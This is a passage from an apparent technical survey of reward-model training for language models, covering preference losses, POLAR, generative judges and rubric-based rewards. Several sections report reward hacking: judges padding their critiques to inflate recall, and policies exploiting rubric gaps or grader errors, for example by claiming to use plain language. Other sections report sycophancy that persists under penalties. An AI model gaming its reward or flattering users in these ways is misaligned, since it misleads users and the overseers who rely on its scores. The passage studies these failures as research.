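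A general preference model avoids the problem by scoring pairs instead of single answers. One way to build it is to give each answer two numbers, say (a₁, a₂) for answer A and (b₁, b₂) for answer B, and set

P(A over B) = σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

Swapping the answers reverses the sign, so the two probabilities always add up to one. If the three answers are evenly spaced around a circle of radius about 0.9, each beats the next with a probability of about two-thirds.

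The drawback is that "the best answer" no longer has a clear meaning, so a developer has to choose another training goal, such as winning as often as possible against a reference policy. Sun and colleagues note that earlier work showed that maximising a Bradley-Terry or Elo score can differ from maximising preferences. How much this matters depends on how often real preferences are circular.

### Absolute quality and uncertainty

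Training a reward model on ratings gives its scores the absolute meaning that Bradley-Terry scores lack. A regression reward model is trained with the loss (r − h)², where r is the model's score for a single answer and h is the rating people gave it. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares regression with Bradley-Terry training on the same answers, which annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The regression model scored 93.0% on RewardBench, slightly more than any of the paper's Bradley-Terry models trained from the same starting point.

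Ratings also lose information, since annotators consistently preferred one of two answers in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a regression model first, then continued training it with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which raised the score to 93.7%.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the single score with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The model needs no new output layer, because it uses the probabilities that the language model already gives to the tokens "1" to "9". Training maximises the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen answer is higher than one drawn for the rejected answer:

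P(chosen over rejected) = Σ p(chosen = s) × p(rejected < s), summed over s = 1 to 9

Suppose the chosen answer has a 30% chance of being rated 6 and a 70% chance of being rated 7, while the rejected answer has a 60% chance of being rated 5 and a 40% chance of being rated 7. The chosen answer gets the higher rating with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.6. Otherwise, the ratings tie or the rejected answer gets the higher one, and both outcomes count as failures in the loss.

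The distribution can also represent disagreement among labellers. A single score would not distinguish an answer that half of them rate 9 and half rate 5 from one that they all rate 7, because both average 7. The team ranks answers by the average of the distribution. Ranking them by the most likely rating instead produced many ties and lowered accuracy by 8.7% to 17.5%.

On the same 32-billion-parameter model, replacing the ordinal loss with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered results by 1.1% to 2.1% across the benchmarks. Adding a margin to the Bradley-Terry loss may recover part of this difference. In the role-play tests, the Bradley-Terry model with a margin averaged 67.9%, close to the ordinal model's 68.1%.

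Training on preferences alone still doesn't tie the ratings to absolute quality, because the loss pushes every chosen answer towards 9 and every rejected answer towards 1, even if the rejected answer was good and the chosen one was better. The team therefore added labels of "bad", "normal" and "good" and trained the model to put its probability in the ranges 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 respectively. This raised the role-play average to 70.2%. On RewardBench, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. With rougher labels, produced mostly by AI, the results on general benchmarks were mixed. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 1.2 points on the correctness part of PPE and lost 2.4 on RewardBench.

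### One score for many qualities

People weigh several qualities when they choose an answer, but the label doesn't record how. A model with several outputs, or heads, can score each quality separately. ArmoRM, the reward model that labelled much of Skywork's first dataset, adds a gating network that sets the weights according to the prompt. In simplified form, the total is

r(x, y) = Σ g_k(x) × r_k(x, y)

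where r_k is the score for quality k and g_k(x) is its weight for prompt x. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.2 for tone. If a coding question gives correctness a weight of 0.8 and tone 0.2, the total is 0.76. If a request for a condolence letter reverses the weights, the total is 0.34.

Separate heads for each attribute make a reward model easier to inspect, but they don't necessarily make it more accurate. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a regression model trained on five attributes scored 92.4% on RewardBench, and one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0%. Annotators probably took correctness and coherence into account when they rated helpfulness, so the extra ratings may have added little information.

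Oprea and Bâra instead gave the reward model measured features of each answer alongside the text: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely its meaning matched the prompt. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, ten language models used as reward models scored below 0.74 without these features on ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking on which guessing gives 0.5. With them, the best reached 0.84. But if labellers favour long answers, a model that receives the length directly can reproduce that bias more exactly.

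### Shortcuts and unfamiliar answers

Length-separating losses pursue the opposite goal and try to keep length out of the score. Zhong and colleagues list length-controlled rewards and causal reward modelling among the methods for making reward models more robust. A typical design has one head for quality and one for length. Their sum has to predict the labels, and an extra term penalises any correlation between the quality head and the answer's length:

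loss = −log σ(gap in quality + gap in length score) + λ × |correlation(quality score, length)|

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. After training, the developer discards the length head.

In the earlier example of 100 factual pairs, discarding the length score leaves only the fact check. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on the original pairs, but rises from 50% to 70% on pairs where length doesn't predict the better response. A benchmark with the same bias as the training data would therefore show this improvement as a drop in accuracy.

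The penalty can also remove credit for real quality. The fact check favours the longer answer in 62% of those pairs because accurate answers tend to be longer there, so a penalty strong enough to eliminate all correlation with length would also weaken the fact check. Causal methods try to avoid this by estimating how the score would change if only the length changed. This requires rewritten answers that keep the content fixed, or assumptions that replace them.

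Removing a known shortcut doesn't help with answers unlike any in the training data. Training a whole language model on a limited set of pairs can overwrite knowledge that those pairs never call for. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) addresses this by constraining the hidden states from which the model computes its score. One way to do so is to keep the layer that predicts text next to the reward head and train both:

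loss = preference loss + λ × text-generation loss

The hidden states then have to remain useful for writing text as well as for ranking answers. If λ is too large, the model learns too little about preferences. The benefit should appear mainly on unfamiliar answers, so a test that resembles the training pairs will understate it.

### POLAR: learning to tell policies apart

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a method that changes what a reward model learns before it is trained on human preferences. Like DPO, POLAR starts from the link between a reward function and the policy that is optimal for it. A model that measures how far one policy is from a desired one could therefore serve as a reward model.

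The POLAR reward model reads a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and its score should be higher when the two answers come from similar policies. For pretraining, one language model writes two answers, A₁ and A₂, and a different one writes B:

loss = −log σ(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B))

This stage needs no human labels because the team knows which model wrote each answer. People then rank three answers to each prompt. The best becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. During reinforcement learning, developers must supply a reference answer for every prompt.

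Dou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, with several versions of the reward model. Each version has 7 billion parameters unless noted. The table shows the policy's average score over 20 benchmarks.

| Training of the policy | Average |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting policy | 56.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the reference answers, no reward model | 56.4 |
| Conventional reward model | 59.7 |
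| With reference answers, no pretraining | 60.8 |
| POLAR: reference answers and pretraining | 63.2 |
| WorldPM, 72 billion parameters | 60.5 |

Pretraining accounts for 2.4 points of POLAR's 6.7-point gain, and the reference answers account for another 1.0. Imitating the reference answers directly did not help, so the policy benefited from having its own attempts compared with them.

POLAR models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters predicted preferences about equally well, but a Llama policy averaged 52.7 after training with the smaller one and 56.3 after training with the larger, a difference that tests on preference pairs alone would not have shown. In separate runs with models of up to 1 billion parameters, doubling model size lowered the pretraining loss by about 3%.

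POLAR pretrains the reward model to recognise which model wrote an answer, the shortcut that Curci and colleagues suspected in delta learning. Training on a large and varied pool of models, and then on human rankings of answers from a single policy, should prevent the reward model from simply identifying the source model. POLAR's dependence on reference answers is a more practical limit, because a reward for similarity could penalise an excellent poem that has little in common with the reference poem.

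### Changing the loss and changing the data

Liu and colleagues tested eight losses on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and the same 80,000 or so pairs. In the table, P is the predicted probability of the labelled choice.

| Loss | How it differs from plain Bradley-Terry | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | – | 93.8 |
| With temperature | Divides the gap by a constant | 93.7 |
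| Focal | Multiplies the loss by (1 − P)^γ, so hard pairs count more | 93.6 |
| Focal with penalty | Discourages near-ties | 93.4 |
| Hinge | Becomes zero once the gap reaches a fixed margin | 93.3 |
| Tempered log | Changes the curvature of the logarithm | 92.9 |
| Margin squared error | Pulls every gap towards the same margin | 92.3 |
| Cross-entropy | Classifies each answer separately | 87.6 |

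With about 3,000 test items, each score is uncertain by roughly half a point, so the top few losses are hard to distinguish, but none of the seven alternatives improved the score. Changing the data mattered more, since the same model had scored almost six points lower when trained on the older mixture of 700,000 pairs.

All eight losses use only the fact that one answer beat the other. The experiment is therefore good evidence against changing how the loss uses that fact, but it doesn't test whether preference strengths, ratings or disagreement add useful information. The gains in *HelpSteer2-Preference* came from losses that used such information.

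In their 2025 paper on Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues compared published reward models built on Gemma-2-27B. Every variant with a modified loss had a lower average score than the original Skywork model, which used the plain loss. They caution that the comparison covers one series of models and that the result doesn't extend to all modifications. The result also varies by benchmark. On RewardBench 2, a variant called QRM, which predicts a distribution of rewards, scored 76.7%, while the original scored 75.3%.

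Finished reward models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of the training objective. A fair comparison would use the same base model, because the base model affects a reward model's accuracy and, as Malik and colleagues found, which answers it favours, whatever data it is trained on. It would also use the same prompts and answers, tune the learning rate separately for each loss, repeat each run, and finally train policies with the resulting reward models. The comparisons below meet some of these conditions.

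| Study | Held fixed | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, *HelpSteer2-Preference* | 70B Llama, prompts and answers | Loss and type of label | 91.5% to 93.7% on RewardBench |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | 32B Qwen model | Bradley-Terry or ordinal loss | Ordinal better by 1.1% to 2.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, *Skywork-Reward* | 27B Gemma, plain loss | Dataset | 88.1% to 93.8% on RewardBench |
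| Wang and colleagues, *HelpSteer3-Preference* | 70B Llama, scaled loss | Dataset | 73.6% to 82.4% on RM-Bench |
| Liu and colleagues, *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 8B Llama, plain loss | About 77,000 or 26 million pairs | 69.1% to 85.8% on seven benchmarks |

*HelpSteer2-Preference* comes closest to a fair test of objectives. Its best method cut the RewardBench error rate by about a quarter, from 8.5% with the plain loss to 6.3%. But the largest changes in the table come from data. The Skywork-Reward-V2 comparison slightly overstates the effect of data, because the team also changed some training settings between the two generations.

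Data affects benchmark results more than the loss does, partly because a poor dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of bad labels, whereas most sensible losses lead to similar rankings. Most benchmarks also measure only the order of responses, so they can miss the effects of several new objectives, which mainly change the gaps between scores, the model's confidence or its sensitivity to style.

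The two effects may also depend on each other. Liu and colleagues compared losses only on data they had already filtered, which left few mistakes for a mistake-tolerant loss to correct. Simulations by Sun and colleagues suggest that the ranking of losses can reverse as labels get worse. Testing this would require training full-sized reward models with every loss, on both clean and noisy data with real labels, and then using those reward models to train policies.

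### Where the two approaches combine

Many new objectives need labels that record more than which answer was preferred. A margin loss needs preference strengths, regression needs ratings, and the ordinal model's quality ranges need people or AI models to mark answers as good or bad. A developer who has only plain choices can't recover this information by changing the objective. *HelpSteer2-Preference* collected its labels and designed its loss together, and Wang and colleagues then used the scaled loss on the specialists' labels in *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

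POLAR applies the Bradley-Terry loss to a very large set of synthetic comparisons, but the model receives a different input and learns a different relation between answers. It therefore fits neither category well, and attributing its gains to the data or to the objective is largely a matter of wording.

Theory about the loss can also change how teams collect data. Sun and colleagues point out that neither the Bradley-Terry model nor a classifier requires both answers in a pair to belong to the same prompt. Answers to different prompts usually differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to identify. In one of their calculations, doubling the variance in quality raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 72.5%. In their experiments, comparisons across prompts produced better reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar. However, a reward model supplied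 those labels, and it can compare any two answers by their scores. People may find it much harder to compare answers to unrelated prompts, such as a sonnet and an explanation of a tax form.

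## Reward models that write out their judgement or follow rubrics

Most of the reward models in the last two sections turn an answer into a number without writing anything. A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write. It reads the prompt, one or more answers and an instruction to judge them, then writes criteria, a critique and finally a score for each answer or a choice between them. A short program extracts the scores or choice from the text.

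Sampling a judge repeatedly produces slightly different judgements, which developers can combine. Suppose a judge scores two answers four times, with marks out of ten, and gives 7 and 7, 8 and 6, 6 and 7, and 8 and 7. One judgement is a tie and one favours the second answer, but the first answer has the higher total, 29 to 27. Adding up scores also makes ties rarer, which helps in GRPO because the policy learns nothing from a group of answers with identical scores. A conventional scalar model gives the same number every time, so running it again adds no information.

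### How DeepSeek-GRM learns to judge

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, first tested whether written criteria, which they call principles, help a judge. On RewardBench's hard chat pairs, GPT-4o was right 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. Accuracy rose to 77.8% when the team kept only principles that had led to a correct verdict, but this selection required the correct labels. Good principles seemed to help, but GPT-4o didn't reliably write them.

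The team therefore trained a model, DeepSeek-GRM, to write principles as part of each judgement:

1. An older DeepSeek model writes three judgements for each item in a set of labelled preferences. The team discards judgements that favour the wrong answer, along with items the model gets right all three times, and fine-tunes Gemma-2-27B on the rest.
2. Reinforcement learning with GRPO continues the training on 237,000 items. A judgement earns 1 if it gives the highest score to the answer labelled as best, and −1 if it doesn't.
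3. A separate scalar model, the meta reward model, learns to predict whether a judgement is correct. When DeepSeek-GRM writes 32 judgements, the meta reward model picks the 16 most promising, and only their scores count.

For comparison, the team trained a Bradley-Terry model from the same base model on the preference data from step 2. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Bradley-Terry | DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 32 judgements | 32 judgements, filtered |
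|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 90.4 |
| PPE preference | 68.3 | 64.7 | 65.3 | 67.2 |
| PPE correctness | 66.7 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

The Bradley-Terry model scores higher than DeepSeek-GRM on both parts of PPE, even when DeepSeek-GRM uses 32 filtered judgements. DeepSeek-GRM's higher average comes from the other two benchmarks, especially RMB's harmlessness questions.

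Extra votes soon add little. One randomly sampled judgement averaged 67.9%, voting over eight averaged 70.6% and voting over 32 averaged 71.0%. The single judgement in the table does better because it always takes the most likely next token. If every judgement had an independent 68% chance of being right on every item, a majority of nine would be right 87% of the time. Many of the model's errors evidently recur across samples, so voting can't remove them.

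On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter model matched a single judgement from a version with 671 billion parameters. Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that extra sampling can help more than a larger model. However, they trained the larger model with only a shortened form of step 1 and no reinforcement learning, so the comparison favours sampling.

### What RM-R1 and J1 do differently

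Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built *RM-R1*, a judge that classifies the task before comparing two answers. For chat, it writes a weighted rubric and applies it. For maths, code and other reasoning tasks, it solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its solution. Three of the six versions start from ordinary Qwen models, which learn to imitate about 8,700 written judgements before reinforcement learning. Stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3, wrote these judgements to justify a known label. The other three versions start from models that had already learned to reason at length, and skip the imitation step.

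The choice of criteria can decide the verdict. In one example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One answer lists 11 symptoms, some of them atypical, and the other lists seven that are more representative. RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% of the weight and chose the more accurate answer. A version trained without the imitation stage gave 40% to relevance, left accuracy out of its rubric and chose the longer list.

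Even so, reinforcement learning accounted for most of the improvement. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 85.8% on RewardBench before training, 89.5% after reinforcement learning alone and 91.4% with the imitation stage, rubrics and task classification added.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models as judges without human preference labels. For 17,000 chat prompts, they produced the worse answer in each pair by having a language model alter the instruction and answer the altered version. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer was one with the wrong result. To discourage the judge from preferring whichever answer comes first, they showed it each pair in both orders and gave a consistency reward only if it was right both times. Another version of J1 scores each answer separately, so order can't affect it.

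This training raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score on JudgeBench from 48.6% to 60.0%. A pair of responses counted as correct only if the judge was right in both orders. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model with no special training as a judge, scored 68.9%.

### Why writing can help, and what it costs

A generative model can write down intermediate results and use them, so it can work through a calculation before deciding which answer is right, whereas a scalar model has to score an answer in one pass through a fixed number of layers. The best RM-R1 model scored 91.8% on the maths part of RM-Bench, where earlier reward models had reached 73%. Chen and colleagues also trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model on the same data. The version that reasons first averaged 81.2% on three benchmarks, while the version that names the better answer immediately averaged 77.4%.

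Writing a critique is less useful when the judge model can't solve the problem itself. DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8% on PPE correctness, but 91.6% when Liu, Wang and colleagues put the correct answer in its prompt. It could compare an answer with a reference quite well, but often couldn't work out the correct answer.

A good scalar model can still come close to a reasoning model. On JudgeBench, Liu, Zeng and colleagues report 80.0% for their scalar Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 86.2% for o3-mini. The scalar model did better on knowledge questions, perhaps because reasoning can't supply facts that a model lacks.

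*R-Align* tested newer judges, from the second half of 2025, on pairs from RewardBench 2. GPT-5's chat version chose correctly in 93.4% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning in 93.1% and Gemini 3 Pro in 92.0%. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller open model, reached 87.9%. These figures are higher than the benchmark's usual scores partly because the judge chose between two answers instead of four. Extended reasoning did not always help, as GPT-5's reasoning version was slightly less accurate than its chat version on all three benchmarks in the study. No judge exceeded 70% accuracy on the human votes in PPE.

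Written judgements take far more compute than scalar scores. To score two 500-token answers, a scalar model processes about 1,000 tokens. A generative model processes the same 1,000 and then generates perhaps 1,000 more, one at a time. If it generates 32 judgements, it processes about 33,000 tokens in total. Using 32 votes raised J1's overall PPE score by only 0.8 points for the larger model and 1.5 for the smaller.

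Judges that compare pairs also need many judgements per prompt. A GRPO group of eight answers contains 28 pairs, which require 56 judgements if the judge compares each pair in both orders. DeepSeek-GRM avoids this by scoring a whole list of answers in a single output, with almost no change in accuracy. Chen and colleagues point out that the policy can generate its next batch of answers while the judge scores the previous one, which saves time but doesn't reduce computation.

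### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Judges with nearly the same accuracy can have opposite effects on a policy. *R-Align* compares RRM-32B, a specialised judge, with Qwen3-14B, whose scores differ by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. It uses each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on chat, science, coding and instruction-following tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

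The team attributes this to RRM-32B more often choosing the right answer for the wrong reason. In one of the paper's examples, a user says a presentation went terribly. The better answer is sympathetic and also contains a bulleted list. A judge that prefers it for the list gets the label right, but a policy trained by this judge may learn to write lists. On HelpSteer3, the reasons behind 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

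The remedy is to grade the rationale as well as the verdict. Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference explanation for each training pair, based on the correct label or on human reviewers' comments. During reinforcement learning, another model checks whether the judge's rationale identifies the same decisive points as the reference. The judge receives a reward of 1 if both the verdict and the rationale pass, and 0 otherwise.

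Training on verdicts alone raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with mismatched rationales from 40.0% to 46.9%. Grading the rationales too gave 76.3% accuracy and lowered that share to 29.2%. The next table shows how a Qwen3-8B policy performed on eight tests after training with each judge. Its average before training was 53.9.

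| Training of the judge | 8B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Verdicts only | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Verdicts and rationales | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Training the judge to predict labels barely improved the policy, and with the smaller judge it made the policy slightly worse. Nearly all the policies' gains were in general chat, while their maths scores mostly stayed level or fell.

The share of pairs on which a judge gets both the verdict and the reasons right correlated with the policies' results at 0.92 or higher on each benchmark, while accuracy alone correlated at 0.38 or lower. These correlations are based on only a handful of judges, several of them produced by the method being tested. A written rationale also may not have caused the verdict, so a judge could learn to write better explanations while still relying on the same superficial cues. But the improvement in the policies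 suggests that more than the explanations changed.

### Learning from people's written feedback

Most of the reference explanations in *R-Align* come from a model. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the comments that HelpSteer3's specialists wrote to explain their choices. They argue that rewarding only the verdict works worse for judges than for maths, because a faulty derivation rarely ends in the right number, while a judge choosing between two answers can guess correctly half the time. About 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 came with a flawed critique, as did 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model.

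In their method, GPT-5 mini extracts the main points from the human comment and the judge's critique, then measures the overlap. Suppose the person made three points and the judge made four, two of which match. Precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3, and the F1 score, which combines them, is 0.57. A wrong verdict earns a reward of 0, and a right one earns 1, plus a bonus if the F1 score is above 0.5. Rewarding recall alone tended to cause reward hacking, presumably because a judge can raise its recall by listing as many faults as possible.

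Comparing a critique with a human comment is much easier than judging the critique on its own. In a small sample of 49 hand-labelled critiques, GPT-5 mini was right 86% of the time when it compared their main points with those of a human comment, and 49% of the time when it assessed the critiques directly.

Few preference datasets include written comments, so Wang, Wang and colleagues train a meta reward model to predict the combined reward for pairs that have only labels. They keep updating it as the judge changes during training. They report that the method works about as well as having human comments for all the data.

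### How rubric rewards work

RM-R1 writes a new rubric each time it compares two answers. Other systems fix the criteria before training begins, so the grader only judges how well each answer meets them. People, a model, or both together can write the criteria, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025).

Gaebler and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 rubric items. Each item covers one behaviour, and a higher score always means more of that behaviour. Overly harsh and overly soft feedback therefore have separate items.

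The usual way to combine the grades is a weighted sum. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) rescales the sum to run from 0 to 1:

reward = (total − lowest possible total) / (highest possible total − lowest possible total)

Suppose a user writes that their father has chest pain and a numb arm, and a rubric has four items.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
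|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to call an ambulance now | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advice to keep him sitting and at rest | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plain language | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suggestion to wait and see if the pain passes | −4 | No | Yes | No |
| Total | | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Reward | | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The possible totals run from −4 to 8, so answer A scores (6 + 4) / 12, or 0.83. Answer B scores lower because it contradicts its own advice. If the last item had a weight of −1, B would score 0.89 and A 0.78, and training would favour the contradictory answer.

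Weights can also come from data. Gaebler and colleagues had each of three models rank sets of answers and grade them on 89 of the items, then fitted the weights that best reproduced the rankings. For Gemma 3 12B, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages it. The team could see and correct this error, which would be much harder in a scalar model with billions of parameters.

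### Results on open-ended tasks

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, apply a checklist to the reasoning a policy writes before it answers. GPT-4o looks at a preference pair and lists the considerations that make the chosen answer better. A Qwen3 model then grades the policy's reasoning on each consideration, at one of five levels from 2 to 10. The average, s, becomes

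checklist reward = max(0, (s − 6) / 4)

so merely adequate reasoning earns nothing. A conventional reward model scores the final answer, and the policy receives a bonus only for the part of the checklist reward that this score doesn't already predict.

The team trained five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with and without the checklist. When GPT-4.1 judged the answers, the checklist-trained models' win rate exceeded their loss rate by 7.7 to 10.9 percentage points. The checklists and the judgements came from the same model family, so some of this margin may reflect shared preferences.

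Changing a rubric's weights can also change how the trained model behaves. When Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on fulfilling requests, the trained models became more helpful but also more harmful. When they penalized sycophancy more heavily, the models' ratings of a text depended less on whether the user claimed to like it, even for kinds of text absent from training.

The grader measured sycophancy by comparing the answer with new answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion. It needed this comparison because a model that agrees with a user may have given the same answer anyway. Some sycophancy remained even under large penalties, partly because of grading errors.

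### How policies exploit rubrics

A policy can exploit gaps in the rubric or mistakes by the grader. In the chest-pain example, answer C could get full marks even if it put the advice to call an ambulance after ten paragraphs on heart disease, because no rubric item covers how soon the advice appears. It could also get the point for plain language just by saying that it uses plain language, if the grader wrongly accepts the claim. In the medical run in *Rubric Dropout*, the rubric score kept rising after a stricter measure had begun to fall, which shows that such gaps matter in practice.

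Gaebler and colleagues optimised against the rubric less strongly than reinforcement learning would. They fine-tuned policies on the highest-scoring answers from a fixed set, so training could not uncover new exploits over thousands of steps. They warn that the rubric does not directly control any behaviour it omits, and that such behaviour may change as the policy is optimised for a higher score.

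### Whether rubrics remove the bottleneck

A rubric divides one judgement into several: which criteria to include, how much each should count and whether an answer meets them. This helps when a judge can assess answers but lacks the right criteria. Yue and colleagues' written guides, for example, made the same judge much more accurate on RewardBench 2 by supplying the missing criteria, which largely removed the bottleneck.

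A better rubric helps less when the grader lacks the knowledge or skill it needs. The very weak grader in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* did harm even though it had a rubric. An item such as "contains no factual errors" leaves the grader with the same problem as a scalar reward model. A more specific item can solve this problem by including the fact to check, as the reference answers did for DeepSeek-GRM, but then whoever writes the rubric has to know the answer.
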